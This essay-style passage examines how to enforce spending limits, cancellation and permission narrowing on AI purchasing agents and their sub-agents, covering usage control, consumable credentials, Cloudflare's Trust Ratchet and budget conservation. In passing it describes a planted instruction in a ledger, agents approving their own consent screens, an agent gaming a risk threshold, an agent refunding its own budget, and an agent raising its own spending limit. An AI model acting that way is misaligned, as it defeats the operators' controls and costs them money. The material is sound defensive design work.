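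With introspection, a supplier could ask the authorization server before every order whether the token was still active, and the server could report it as inactive once the run had spent its $5,000. The standard query identifies the token but need not include the price, so the suppliers would have to report their sales separately. Even if they reported promptly, the run could exceed its limit. Suppose $500 remains and both suppliers query the server at the same moment. Each learns that the token is active and accepts a $500 order, which brings the total to $5,500. To prevent this, the server has to check the balance and deduct the price in a single step.

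With *step-up consent*, a server rejects a request until the manager has given fresh approval. The server could require this for any order above $300, since the amount is in the request. To require it once the run had spent $4,000, the server would again need the running total. It could also require approval for every order. The manager would then do the counting, and she might remember that the company had cancelled the programme. This seems reasonable for ten orders, but South warns that users who face thousands of such requests will start to approve them by reflex.

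The request may also give the user too little information. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a woman asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic, and on Tuesday she receives a request for permission to book a park. The consent screen lists the scopes but doesn't mention the picnic, the park or the fee. Chen and colleagues also point out that an agent may be able to click "Approve" itself, and they recommend a confirmation that it can't fake, such as one on the user's phone.

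### Where a bank keeps the total

British banks already operate an OAuth-based scheme with cumulative limits. Under *variable recurring payments*, a customer lets a payment company take varying amounts from her bank account without approving each payment. Her consent limits the size of each payment and the total over a period, such as a week or a month. The payment company registers these terms with the bank, the customer signs in to the bank to approve them, and the bank issues a token linked to its record of the consent. The bank then adds up the payments and rejects any that would exceed a limit.

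The UK's competition regulator originally required the largest banks to support these payments only for moving money between a customer's own accounts, so buying samples this way is just an illustration. Suppose a consent runs from Monday to Friday, with limits of £500 per payment and £5,000 per week. The bank would accept the tenth £500 payment and reject the eleventh, as the manager wants. A system built on OAuth can therefore enforce a cumulative limit.

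The scheme works because one bank counts the payments. Every payment leaves the same account, the bank has to process each one anyway, and the agent can't alter the bank's records. Schneider gives a general reason to favor this arrangement. When everything a policy depends on happens at one component, only that component has to be trustworthy, and enforcement needs less communication. The token itself still contains no running total, so the counterexample refutes the broad claim about OAuth systems but not the narrower claim about tokens and scopes.

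The same arrangement fails when the bank can't see all the spending. A second account at another bank, with its own consent, would double the limit. The agent could also order £10,000 worth of samples in a week without making any payments if suppliers let the company pay after 30 days. The bank might later refuse half the payments, but the company would already owe the money. Spending that never passes through the account, such as on computing time, doesn't count toward the limit.

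A limit of £5,000 per calendar month resets on the first of the month, so a run from late January to early February could spend £10,000. Such a limit is a rate limit, and it works as a budget only if the consent ends before the period does.

### When nobody needs the part

At 14:00 on Wednesday the bank would have a valid consent with £1,800 left, and at 15:00 it would make a £400 payment even though the company had cancelled the programme.

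The argument about the tenth and eleventh orders also applies to justification. Suppose the company cancels the programme at 14:00 on one Wednesday but not on another. The agent isn't told about the cancellation, so it does the same things on both days. At 15:00 the queued $400 order arrives at the gateway with the same role, scopes and token, and with $3,200 already spent. The gateway should block the order on the first Wednesday and allow it on the second, but everything it can check is the same on both days.

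This case is harder than the $5,000 limit. A monitor with a memory can distinguish nine orders from ten because the records of the agent's actions differ. On the two Wednesdays, even complete records of its actions would be identical. Schneider's monitors rely only on what they observe of a system, but that system can be much larger than one agent. If the monitor also watched the company's project database, it would observe the cancellation. "No orders after a cancellation" would then be a safety property that it could enforce, like the spending limit.

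The company could also create a role for the task, such as "sample buyer for this programme", and delete it when the programme ends, or it could include a task number in the scope. These labels identify which authority to remove. But cancelling the task doesn't change them, so a person or program has to remove the role or token when that happens.

Removing a role is fairly easy. The company can also replace it with one that only allows canceling orders, so the agent can still take the $400 order out of the queue. Withdrawing authority is harder with OAuth. Chen and colleagues point out that its standard revocation procedure handles one token at a time and has no single command to revoke all the authority connected to a task. To do that, an application has to keep its own list of which tokens belong to which task. If the purchasing agent and its two sub-agents each have a separate authorization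 from each of two suppliers, the company has to find and revoke six authorizations. Some newer proposals address this by linking tokens to a stored mission.

When the justification for continuing weakens gradually, a database has no single event to record. The manager could decide in advance that the run ends after five unsuitable suppliers in a row, which would turn the judgement into another count, but she could hardly set such a rule for every possible reason to stop.

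Shi and colleagues propose replacing static roles with permissions that depend on how far the system can trust the agent at that moment. An action would go ahead without a person's approval only if trust in the agent's information and plan, divided by the risk of the action, exceeded a threshold. This might stop an agent that an attacker has deceived. But it might not stop the purchasing agent after the programme behind the manager's instructions has ended, because the agent's information can still come from reliable sources and its plan can still follow those instructions exactly.

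### What roles and scopes can carry, trigger and compute

| | Carry | Trigger | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core roles | Permission for a kind of order, with a maximum per order | An end to ordering, when an administrator removes the role | Whether an active role has the permission |
| Temporal roles | The same, plus hours of use and limits on active time and activations | The same, plus an automatic end when the time or activations run out | The same, plus the time and activations used |
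| Scopes and authorization details | A limit or a task label, fixed when the server issues the token | An end to access, through expiry, revocation or a refused refresh | Nothing by themselves; the resource server checks the token and the request |

Roles and scopes can therefore end a run's access, but something else has to establish that the run should end, unless the reason is a date or, with temporal roles, an amount of time or a number of activations. To enforce the $5,000 limit, the company needs to check every order against a single total. To stop the $400 order on Wednesday, it needs an enforcement point that checks an up-to-date record of the task.

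## Access decisions that take account of what the run has already done

Roles and scopes don't include a running total or a current record of the task, but access control theory has covered both for more than twenty years. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed a framework in which using a resource can change the facts that later decisions depend on, and the system keeps checking after it grants access. They were thinking mainly of e-books, music files and medical records, but their rule for a customer with prepaid credit fits the purchasing agent almost unchanged.

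### Usage control

In older models of access control, a right exists whether or not anyone is using it, and its holder can use it repeatedly until somebody revokes it. Under *usage control*, the system works out at each request whether the right exists. Park and Sandhu base the decision on three kinds of requirement:

- *Authorizations* test attributes of the requester and the resource, such as a customer's credit and the price of an e-book.
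- *Obligations* are things that somebody has to do, such as accept a licence. This need not be the requester. A child who wants to join a website may need a parent to agree.
- *Conditions* concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

A system can check these requirements before use, during use, or both. Some attributes, such as a job title, change only when an administrator changes them. Others are *mutable*, meaning they change as a side effect of use. Role-based access control is among the simplest cases in this framework. It checks attributes once, before use, and updates nothing, so it could not distinguish the tenth $500 order from the eleventh.

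For a customer *s* who wants to exercise a right *r* on an object *o* and pays from prepaid credit, Park and Sandhu write:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ credit(*s*) ≥ value(*o*, *r*)

credit(*s*) becomes credit(*s*) − value(*o*, *r*)

This is the depletion rule, with credit in place of the remaining balance *b*.

### The purchasing agent's policy

The manufacturer could write its own policy in the same form, counting up from zero instead of down from $5,000:

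Before an order: allowed ⇒ spent + price ≤ 5,000 and programme = active

Then: spent becomes spent + price

During the run: stopped ⇐ programme ≠ active

The arrows point in different directions because passing the first test is necessary but not sufficient for an order to go through, whereas one failed test is sufficient for stopping. Another rule, such as the limit of $500 per order, may still block an order that passes the first test.

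At 15:00 on Wednesday, the queued $400 order would pass the spending test but fail the programme-status test. The policy therefore covers both the budget and at least one way a run can lose its justification.

The third line needs care because an ongoing check in Park and Sandhu's model can only interrupt a use that is still in progress. It could interrupt a song, which takes a few minutes to play, but not an order, which is placed in an instant. The company therefore has to treat the whole run as one long use that begins on Monday, with each order as a short use inside it. The ongoing check then applies even when there are no requests to decide on. It should withdraw only the right to pursue the task, because the agent still needs the right to cancel orders.

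The total also has to cover the whole run because, as with role activations, a separate count for each sub-agent would multiply the limit. Park and Sandhu leave delegation to later work, so their core model doesn't specify how several agents should share one total.

It also leaves open where the status "active" comes from. Park and Sandhu note that attributes need a trusted and timely source, and they leave this to whoever builds the system. For the purchasing agent, someone has to connect the gateway to the project database, and the agent must not be able to edit the entry. The programme's status also covers only one reason to stop. If the agent finds a good supplier on Tuesday, the programme is still active, and the policy lets the agent continue buying samples. The company could add a "supplier found" attribute, but it would have to think of that on Monday and decide who sets the value.

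Researchers differ on how well usage control can represent the purpose of an activity. Van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025), in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*, write that usage control systems do not address purpose. Akaichi and Kirrane (2022), in their survey of the field, *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, treat it as one more condition, for instance that a marketing company may use data only for scientific purposes. Both descriptions seem partly right, because a policy can easily include a purpose but a program can't easily establish whether an action still serves it. In van Binsbergen and colleagues' design, privacy experts supply the case-specific judgements, and software uses them to derive an authorization.

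### Checking while the run continues

Park and Sandhu's model assumes that an ongoing requirement holds at every moment, but real systems check at intervals or when something happens. If the gateway looked up the programme's status every minute, it would make 1,440 checks a day for each run, or about 17 a second for a company with 1,000 runs. An ordinary database can handle that. Checks that need more than a lookup are the expensive ones. Asking the manager every minute whether she still wants a supplier would take up time worth far more than the samples.

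Later systems are designed to check less often without missing a change. UCON+, a 2023 extension of Park and Sandhu's model, monitors attributes and re-evaluates an authorization when one changes. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, it can then revoke the authorization and end the activity. Under this approach, the cancellation would trigger the check at 14:00. But if the cancellation message got lost, nothing would trigger the check, so the company would still want an occasional routine one.

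U-XACML adds usage control to XACML, a standard language for access policies. Its developers applied it to Grid computing, in which organisations share computers. Broad policies governed access to a service, and more detailed ones monitored the resources it consumed. For attributes that change during use, the developers only approximated continuous control and accounted for the risk of acting on an outdated value.

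This risk can be very small. If the programme has a 1% chance of being cancelled on any given day, and cancellation is equally likely at any time, the chance of it happening in a particular ten-minute period is about 0.007%. For a $400 order, relying on a status that is ten minutes old adds an expected loss of about three cents. A company could reasonably accept this for samples but require a fresh check before signing a $2 million supply contract, where the expected loss is about $140.

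Despite these systems, usage control seems to have remained mostly a research subject. In 2004 Park and Sandhu described ongoing authorization as "rarely implemented". Van Binsbergen and colleagues still describe ordinary role-based and attribute-based control as widespread and covering many real situations. This is probably one reason few organisations wanted more. Another may be that much of the research concerned data that its owner had already passed to someone else. To stop a customer from copying a song, for example, the seller needs trustworthy software on the customer's device. Akaichi and Kirrane point out that a usage policy depends on the system's ability to keep validating and enforcing its decisions, which is hard on somebody else's machine.

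The purchasing agent is an easier case in this respect because its orders pass through a gateway that the company owns, and the effects that matter happen there. The remaining work is to make the attributes reliable and keep updates from interfering with each other, which Park and Sandhu left to implementers.

### Credentials that a proof uses up

A gateway can enforce a total over everything that passes through it, but in the earlier case two independent suppliers each kept their own count, which allowed the agent to spend $10,000. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, 2007) offers a way for separate organisations to respect one limit without sharing a database.

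Their starting point is a style of access control in which the requester has to prove that it may act. The premises are digitally signed statements, such as "the bank lets Alice make payments", and the enforcement point checks the proof. In ordinary logic, a premise remains available however often a proof uses it. This suits a statement like "Alice is an employee" but not "Alice may spend $100". *Linear logic* treats some premises as resources that a proof consumes. Bowers and colleagues write:

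Γ; Δ ⊢ *F*

This means that *F* can be proved using each premise in Δ exactly once and the premises in Γ any number of times. A proof that uses the same $100 twice would be invalid.

The logic prevents double use within one proof, but the requester could copy the signed statement into another proof. So every consumable credential names a *ratifier*, a party that tracks its use and has to consent each time. In one of Bowers and colleagues' examples, a professor who is out of town lets a student open her office once to borrow a book. The student's phone constructs a proof, the ratifier confirms that he hasn't used the credential before, and the door opens. The ratifier's signature covers only this proof, which includes a random number that the door has just issued, so the student can't reuse the signature the next day.

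Choosing when to use up the credential was difficult. If the door used it up while checking the proof, the same proof could be valid at one moment and invalid the next, and nobody could tell by examining it. If the phone used it up while searching for a proof, it would waste credentials on failed attempts. Bowers and colleagues therefore have the ratifier record the use after the phone has completed the proof and before the door checks it.

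The manager could sign a credential that lets the purchasing agent order samples and names the company's finance server as ratifier. Before each order, the agent would send its proof to that server, which would deduct the price from the remaining balance and sign. Either supplier could then verify the signatures without knowing what the agent had ordered from the other. After ten $500 orders, split between the suppliers in any way, the server would refuse to sign another. Bowers and colleagues describe a similar payment, in which a shopper proves to a shopkeeper that he will receive $100 and her bank's ratifier deducts the money.

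The server could also refuse after the cancellation, because a ratifier may inspect the whole proof before it consents. But the logic accounts only for the use of credentials, so the server, like the gateway, would have to get information about the programme in some other way.

A proof may depend on several consumable credentials with different ratifiers. Buying a cinema ticket uses up both money and a seat, and the customer shouldn't lose the money if the last seat has just gone. Bowers and colleagues require that either all the ratifiers record the use or none do. They use a contract-signing protocol, in which either every party obtains all the signatures or nobody does. The protocol needs a trusted third party to settle disputes. Bowers and colleagues warn against giving this role to the requester, which could cheat to gain unlimited use of a credential. The same warning would apply to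 an agent.

The number of messages needed for this guarantee grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, so going from two ratifiers to five multiplies it by roughly 16. In Bowers and colleagues' prototype, the signing protocol took longer than checking the proof, which took about 50 milliseconds with ten credentials. They expect typical proofs to need at most two consumable credentials. Keeping a single record is simpler. In *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning tracked use-once certificates in one database and found that consulting it added no significant overhead in practice.

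A supplier may also fail to deliver after the ratifier has deducted the price. Bowers and colleagues compare this to a rained-off baseball game, where the ticket holder has to get a refund by some means outside the logic. If a run has a budget, someone other than the agent should decide whether to add a refund back to it. Otherwise the agent could restore its budget by reporting failed deliveries.

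### A ceiling that only comes down

An agent's past actions can also be a reason to restrict it even when no money is involved. In August 2026 Cloudflare, a network and security company, published a design based on this idea. Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model* that permission for one action should not carry over to the next. Each access decision depends on the agent's identity, its task, and the sensitive resources the run has already accessed. The model applies to the whole run, including any sub-agents.

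When a run starts, the system fixes its *ceiling*, the most authority the run may hold. The system starts with a task template that a person has approved in advance for that type of work. It then removes anything that the person behind the task or the agent service isn't allowed to do, and anything that the resource owners forbid. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling but never for more. If it needs more, somebody has to authorize a new task.

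From then on, authority can only shrink. If *C*₀ is the ceiling and *C*ₖ is what remains after *k* restrictions, then:

*C*₀ ⊇ *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂ ⊇ …

Silverlock calls the mechanism that removes authority the Trust Ratchet. The policy lists in advance which events trigger it and what each removes, so neither the agent nor the model decides. Renewing a credential doesn't restore lost authority, and not even a person can lift a restriction during the run.

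Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that reconciles a finance team's accounts every night. Its ceiling lasts ten minutes and includes five operations: fetching a report from a payment processor, reading two ledgers, contacting the processor's support desk, and posting a summary to the finance team's channel. The policy classifies the processor's report as protected. When the report arrives, the *harness*, which is the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, keeps it away from the model until the following steps are complete:

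1. The component that makes access decisions stops accepting the old version of the run's authority. The new version allows only the two ledger reads and the summary.
2. The harness stops any work that began under the old version.
3. The network closes connections that the new version doesn't allow.
4. Every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new version.
5. The harness releases the report to the model.

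If a confirmation is late or missing, the report stays where it is. The confirmations come first because an agent can read a table and send it elsewhere faster than controls designed for people can react. If the model received the report first, a sub-agent could pass it to the support desk while the network was still applying the old rules.

The agent then reads the ledgers, one of which contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply, but the harness rejects the call because the current ceiling, unlike the original, doesn't allow it to contact support. The network would also refuse a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a fixed set of status fields and totals with no free text, which leaves little room for leaking account details.

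This example shows convincingly how an agent's history can justify blocking an action that was acceptable a minute earlier, but it is only an example. Silverlock presents a reference architecture and reports no measurements, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in a design that puts controls in the network. Silverlock also acknowledges that data could leak through a compromised destination that the policy allows or along an unmonitored path, and that a broad policy will block harmless work.

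The design is mainly meant to prevent data leaks, and narrowing an agent's permissions does not determine whether its run should continue. If the finance team no longer needed the reconciliation, the agent could still read both ledgers and post its summary. The ten-minute limit would soon end that run, but it is too short for the purchasing agent, which needs most of a week.

The company could adapt the ratchet by treating either the cancellation or spending that reaches $5,000 as a triggering event that removes every permission except the right to cancel orders. Some other component would have to detect these events. One-way narrowing suits a budget better than a justification, because a justification can return. If the company reinstated the programme on Thursday, the ratchet would require a new task. This seems a reasonable precaution, since the manager would have to look at the task again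 before the agent spent more money.

### Scoring a sequence of actions

A system can look for patterns in what an agent does instead of listing the events that matter. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a protocol that gives each request a risk score based partly on the request itself and partly on the agent's recent history, such as how often it has made similar requests. Depending on the score, the protocol admits the request, denies it, or escalates it for review. An admitted request receives a single-use token. Fernandez cites Schneider's work on monitors to support the claim that an engine without memory cannot enforce limits that depend on the agent's history, whatever its scoring rules.

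In the main test, an agent made 500 requests to transfer money, each acceptable by itself with a risk score of 35. An engine that used the same scoring without history approved all 500. The protocol approved two, started to escalate after three actions, and denied requests after 11.

The test shows that history changes the outcome, but not that two was the right number, because the set-up didn't establish which transfers anyone wanted. The purchasing agent may legitimately place ten $500 orders. A system that approved the first two and escalated the third would send the manager repeated requests for permission she had already given. It could also let a wasteful agent continue if its orders were varied or far enough apart. Repetition can be a sign of a problem, but a budget limits the loss even when no problem is apparent.

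Other tests by Fernandez showed that, in an earlier version of the rules, frequent harmless activity in one context raised an agent's score in unrelated ones. Under those rules, the purchasing agent could have looked up catalogue prices so often that the system blocked an order. The later version counts repetitions separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. This removes the false denials, but the protocol also counts fewer of the run's actions together. If each supplier is a separate resource, orders from one won't raise the score for orders from the other.

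Several agents can likewise obtain more approvals than one. When *N* agents made the same kind of request to a shared resource, the protocol approved exactly 2*N* requests. Fernandez presents this as a success because the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but it is a weakness when a run can create its own sub-agents. The purchasing agent alone gets two approvals, with its two sub-agents it gets six, and a run with 50 agents gets 100.

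An agent that knows the scoring formula can also stay just below the threshold. When Fernandez tested this, denials disappeared although enforcement was still working. The protocol therefore has a separate monitor that tracks how often requests reach the boundary. It detected the change three batches of requests before the rate fell to zero. But a falling rate is ambiguous, because the rate also falls when an agent has learned to behave well.

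Fernandez also used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for rule violations. It found none in more than four billion states of a two-agent version. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with the properties Fernandez specified, but it can't show that those are the properties a company needs. All the figures come from Fernandez's own tests of the protocol's reference implementation.

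### Delay, races and failure

All these designs need a record that several components read and update. Such a record can slow the agent down, return wrong answers when two requests arrive together, and stop everything if it fails. How serious each problem is depends on the task.

Fernandez found that a decision takes less than a microsecond, and that the system handled 920,000 requests a second when the history was in local memory. Adding a five-millisecond delay to each access to the history cut this to 470 requests a second, about one two-thousandth of the original rate. The slowdown would matter to a company whose agents make thousands of tool calls a second, but five milliseconds is irrelevant for a purchasing agent that places ten orders a week. It is also short compared with the time a language model needs to choose its next action.

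A company can reduce the load by consulting the record only before effects, not before every read. This would be enough for the $5,000 limit but not for Silverlock's reconciliation agent, because reading the report triggers that agent's restriction.

Silverlock recommends the standard remedy for simultaneous requests, called *compare-and-set*, which gives each state of the record a version number. Suppose the run has spent $4,500, the record is at version 9, and the two sub-agents each ask to place a $500 order at the same time. The gateway reads the same total for both requests. The first update changes the total to $5,000 on the condition that the record is still at version 9, and the record moves to version 10. The second update also requires version 9, so it fails. The gateway reads the total again, finds no money left, and blocks the second order. Alternatively, a single component can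 make all the updates one after another.

The gateway should update the total before it sends the order. If it crashes between the two steps, the total will include $500 that wasn't spent, which someone can correct later. If it sent the order first, a crash could leave the purchase out of the total, and the run could exceed its limit.

A race between an order and the cancellation is harder to eliminate. The gateway may check the programme's status just before the company cancels it, and the order may reach the supplier just after. Locking the company's records cannot bring back an order that has already been sent. The company can make the interval between the check and the order's arrival very short, but if the cancellation still falls within it, the company depends on the supplier's willingness to cancel the order.

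If the record becomes unavailable, the system can block everything or allow everything. Silverlock requires it to block everything, which engineers call *failing closed*. This is clearly the better choice for sample orders, because an hour's delay does little harm and an hour without limits could cost thousands of dollars. The choice would be less obvious for an agent that keeps a factory's cooling system running. A company could also avoid the shared record by dividing the budget in advance, say $2,500 for each supplier, but then money left over at one supplier couldn't be spent at the other.

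If the gateway blocks everything when the record fails at 14:30 on Wednesday, the agent can't place an order, but it may not be able to cancel one either. The gateway should therefore let the agent withdraw queued orders without consulting the record. It should also check the $400 order again at 15:00, when the order is due to leave, rather than rely on an approval from when the agent queued it.

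## Budgets for a run and its sub-agents

A gateway that keeps one total for the whole run can block the order that would take it past $5,000. It also limits how many orders the agent can place, since each one costs something. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves the general rule. If every step costs at least *c*, and nothing adds to the starting budget *B*, the number of steps *N* satisfies:

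*N* ≤ ⌊*B*/*c*⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The bound holds because the run has at most *B* − *Nc* left after *N* steps, and the balance can't fall below zero. If the cheapest sample costs $150, the agent can place at most 33 orders with $5,000. With the $1,800 left on Wednesday afternoon, it can place at most 12 more.

### Free steps, refunds and renewals

The rule fails if some steps are free. The $5,000 pays for samples, and looking up a price in a supplier's catalogue uses none of it, so the agent could look up prices forever. Steps that cost less and less cause a similar problem. If the first step costs $1, the second 50 cents, the third 25 cents and so on, the total never reaches $2 however many steps the agent takes. The rule therefore needs a fixed minimum cost per step. An account in whole cents has a minimum of one cent, but $5,000 would then allow 500,000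 steps. If the system rounds a charge of 0.4 cents down to zero, there is no minimum.

Refunds weaken the bound too. Suppose the agent orders a $500 sample, returns it and gets $450 back. Each order now costs $50 net, so the agent can place 91 instead of ten. With full refunds, it could keep ordering and returning samples indefinitely. The budget would still limit the company's losses, but not the number of suppliers whose time the agent wasted.

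The bound roughly doubles if the manager adds another $5,000 once, but there is no bound if software adds that amount every Monday. Banu notes that a run with refunds or renewals needs some other guarantee that it will end, and a fixed number of renewals would be one.

The simplest remedy is a second budget, counted in steps, that drops by one with every action, whether or not the action costs money. With 1,000 steps and no top-ups, the run can take at most 1,000 actions. The run can still last a long time, because an agent that is waiting for a quote takes no steps.

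### What to count

Every quantity a budget could measure misses something. In the table, "tokens" are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which its provider bills for, not OAuth credentials.

| Quantity | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Loops, including free ones | A price lookup and a $500 order each count as one |
| Tokens | Use of the model | Charges from other services, and time spent waiting |
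| Time | How long the run lasts | How much several sub-agents can do at once |
| Money | The company's bill | Free actions, and harm that has no price |
| Irreversible effects | Damage that nobody can undo | Harmless waste, and effects that somebody misclassified |

Combining several limits is an old idea. In the 1990s the company General Magic developed Telescript, a language for programs that moved between computers on a network. Each program had a permit that capped its age, its size and its spending.

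Toolkits for building agents commonly let a developer cap the number of turns, and a run that reaches the cap usually ends with an error. But the number of turns is a poor guide to cost. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, quotes figures from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks. By OWASP's figures, a single turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the agent keeps reprocessing a growing record of its work. If the increase were steady, 100 turns would cost about $25, and the last ten would cost about 20 times as much as the first ten. OWASP adds that no single request looks excessive, so limits on individual requests don't catch the total.

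A system may also not know how much of the budget a step uses until the step is over. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of Agent Contracts, a framework that checks an agent's use of resources between actions, so one long call to a model can exceed the budget before the next check. Their own design requires a maximum charge for each operation in advance, such as a cap on the length of the model's answer. If nobody can enforce that maximum, they don't claim that the budget is a hard limit.

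They also keep different quantities in separate accounts. An agent allowed $1,000 and three irreversible effects can't trade $200 for a fourth effect unless somebody has authorized an exchange rate. This seems right for the purchasing agent, since no amount saved on samples should entitle it to disclose another drawing.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes six ceilings for a session: the depth of delegation, the cumulative damage the agent could do, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combination of actions across different domains, and the cost of computing. The infrastructure tracks them, and the agent can't negotiate them. Only some are budgets that an agent uses up. Each irreversible effect leaves fewer for the rest of the session, but reading a confidential file doesn't lower the limit on how sensitive the next one can be.

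### How runs overspend

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents exceeded their budgets, and sorts them by type of failure. The incidents come from several agent frameworks, so the problem isn't limited to one product. But the catalogue can't show how often runs exceed their budgets, because it leaves out the runs that stayed within them.

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint showed one way an attacker could cause an overrun, according to SC Media. They simulated a research assistant that looks up a topic and then follows every related topic it finds, and gave it a poisoned source that always returned more related topics. Without limits on calls or search depth, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both limits, and a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when its tasks multiply too fast, it made one call and spent $0.02.

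This is a vendor's constructed demonstration, and Forcepoint said it had not yet seen such an attack in the real world. The researchers chose the price of two cents per call and the cap of 500 calls, and they could have produced a much larger bill by letting the unprotected agent continue. The comparison also measures only cost, and an agent that stops after one call may not have learned much about its topic. The demonstration still illustrates why a limit has to apply to the whole run, because the agent was following an instruction to investigate related items and each lookup was cheap on its own.

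A run must also be unable to change its own budget. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes how a developer at OX Security, a security company, used up its monthly budget for the AI coding tool Cursor within hours. When he received a notice that he had exceeded the limit, he found that he could raise the company's limit to more than $1 million in his settings, although he was not an administrator. The administrator received no notification.

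The account comes from OX Security, which sells security products, and it concerns a person's mistake. But the company also built a proof of concept in which a malicious link made Cursor's assistant open the billing page and raise the limit. A second link then started an endless loop of requests. If the purchasing agent's credentials let it edit the field that contains "$5,000", an attacker could raise the limit and start a loop in the same way, and the agent might raise the limit without an attacker, just to finish its task.

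According to OX Security, charges also appeared hours or days after the spending. A limit checked against late figures can't block what the run spends in the meantime. If the purchasing agent placed a $400 order every hour and its recorded total were five hours out of date, it could exceed the $5,000 limit by up to $2,000 before the gateway detected it.

### Irreversibility budgets

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a budget for the extent to which an agent's actions can't be undone, which is harder to measure than dollars or steps. Sahoo developed the idea for military agents, where many small actions, each with permission, can add up to a commitment that nobody intended.

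Each action *a* receives a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release authorization scores 1. The system keeps a running sum:

*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*aₜ*)

When *I*(*t*) reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. The agent must also show its planned actions and their projected scores, so that the commander can step in earlier. Anthropic's rough estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, or about four in a run of 500 actions, suggests that such pauses need not be frequent.

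Sahoo's rule can pause an agent too late because it checks the sum after an action. An agent at 4.9 out of 5 could take an action that scores 1 and pause at 5.9. The gateway can avoid this by adding the next action's score before deciding whether to allow it, just as it adds the price of the next order.

Adding the scores may not make sense in the first place. Suppose the manufacturer gives the purchasing agent a limit of 2, and scores each sample order at 0.2 and each disclosure of the part's drawings at 1. The agent may then place ten orders or disclose the drawings twice. Five orders count the same as one disclosure, although the manager might consider ten orders routine and a second disclosure unacceptable. In Sahoo's worked example, each drone has a limit of 5, so under the running sum alone it could take five actions with the maximum score before it had to pause. Separate limits for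 the most serious actions would avoid this.

Actions can also interact. Let *f* be the irreversible harm that a set of actions causes. Simple addition is correct only if, for any two actions:

*f*(*a* and *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

Suppose an agent can delete a file and its backup. Deleting either one is nearly harmless while the other exists, so each deletion might score 0.1. Deleting both destroys the data, which should score 1, but the running sum is only 0.2. The sum can also be too high. If the agent sends the same drawing to the same supplier twice, the second message reveals nothing new, but its score is added both times.

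A company could solve this by scoring each action in the light of what the run has already done:

score of action *j* = *f*(the first *j* actions) − *f*(the first *j* − 1 actions)

Adding these scores cancels every intermediate term, so the sum equals the harm of the whole sequence. Whichever deletion comes first now scores 0.1, and the other scores 0.9. Estimating *f* is difficult because 20 possible actions have 20 simple scores but over a million possible combinations.

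Simple scores plus a list of dangerous pairs would be more practical, since 20 actions form only 190 pairs. Muruaga's system enforces such a list. If the list pairs reading confidential documents with sending external email, an agent that has done one can't do the other in the same session. The system would still allow a dangerous pair that nobody thought to list.

Scores can also change with time. The purchasing agent can easily cancel a sample order in the first hour, but perhaps not after the supplier has shipped the part. A fixed score of 0.2 is too high at first and too low later. Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures need calibration against real behaviour. The framework's only demonstration is a constructed scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing.

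In that scenario, the eight individual limits of 5 add up to 40, but the formation as a whole has a limit of 25. Sahoo adds the collective limit because many agents can each stay within a small budget and still do great damage together. Similarly, agents that each stay within a small spending limit can together spend a large amount of money.

### Two sub-agents, one balance

Suppose the purchasing agent has $1,800 left on Wednesday morning. It hands the remaining purchases to its two sub-agents and gives each a limit of $1,800. This is proper attenuation, because neither sub-agent has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend $3,600.

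Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, point out this gap in one of their own rules. When one agent calls another, the rule gives the second agent the smaller of two amounts, the caller's remaining budget and the second agent's own cap. That works for one call at a time. If an agent opens several calls at once, each may receive the same money. They therefore add a conservation rule:

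*b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *bₙ* ≤ *B*

Here *B* is the parent's remaining budget, *b*₀ is what it keeps, and *b*₁ to *bₙ* are the amounts it gives to its children. Giving the two sub-agents $900 each satisfies the rule and limits their combined spending to $1,800. The same rule applies if one of them divides its $900 among three helpers, so delegation can't increase the total budget anywhere in the tree. As with a shared total, the system has to set each amount aside in a single indivisible step.

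Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never increases from one agent to the next down a chain of delegation. The proof requires every child to start from the amount its parent has already consumed. Applied to the $5,000 limit, each sub-agent would start at $3,200 instead of zero. But two sub-agents that both start at $3,200 can each spend another $1,800, bringing the total to $6,800. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares each agent only with the one above it and doesn't add up spending by agents at the same level.

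Some agent credentials have the same gap. Zhu and Wang describe AIP, a protocol for agent identity whose tokens include a dollar ceiling that can only fall as one agent passes authority to the next. But the ceiling applies to each token separately, so other software has to keep the running total, as with OAuth tokens. That total is needed because two sub-agents can safely hold the same narrow permission, but money spent by one is no longer available to the other.

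*Token Budgets* addresses the problem inside a single program, using a small library written in the programming language Rust, with a core of about 225 lines. A program that stores a budget as an ordinary number can easily copy it and give the full amount to two sub-agents by accident. The library makes the budget an *affine* value, which a program can use at most once. Once a parent agent gives its budget to a sub-agent, the compiler rejects any code in which the parent tries to use it again. Bowers and colleagues' consumable credentials rest on a similar idea, but here the check happens before the program runs. The protection doesn't extend to sub-agents that run on different machines and exchange messages, because a compiler can't stop a message from arriving twice.

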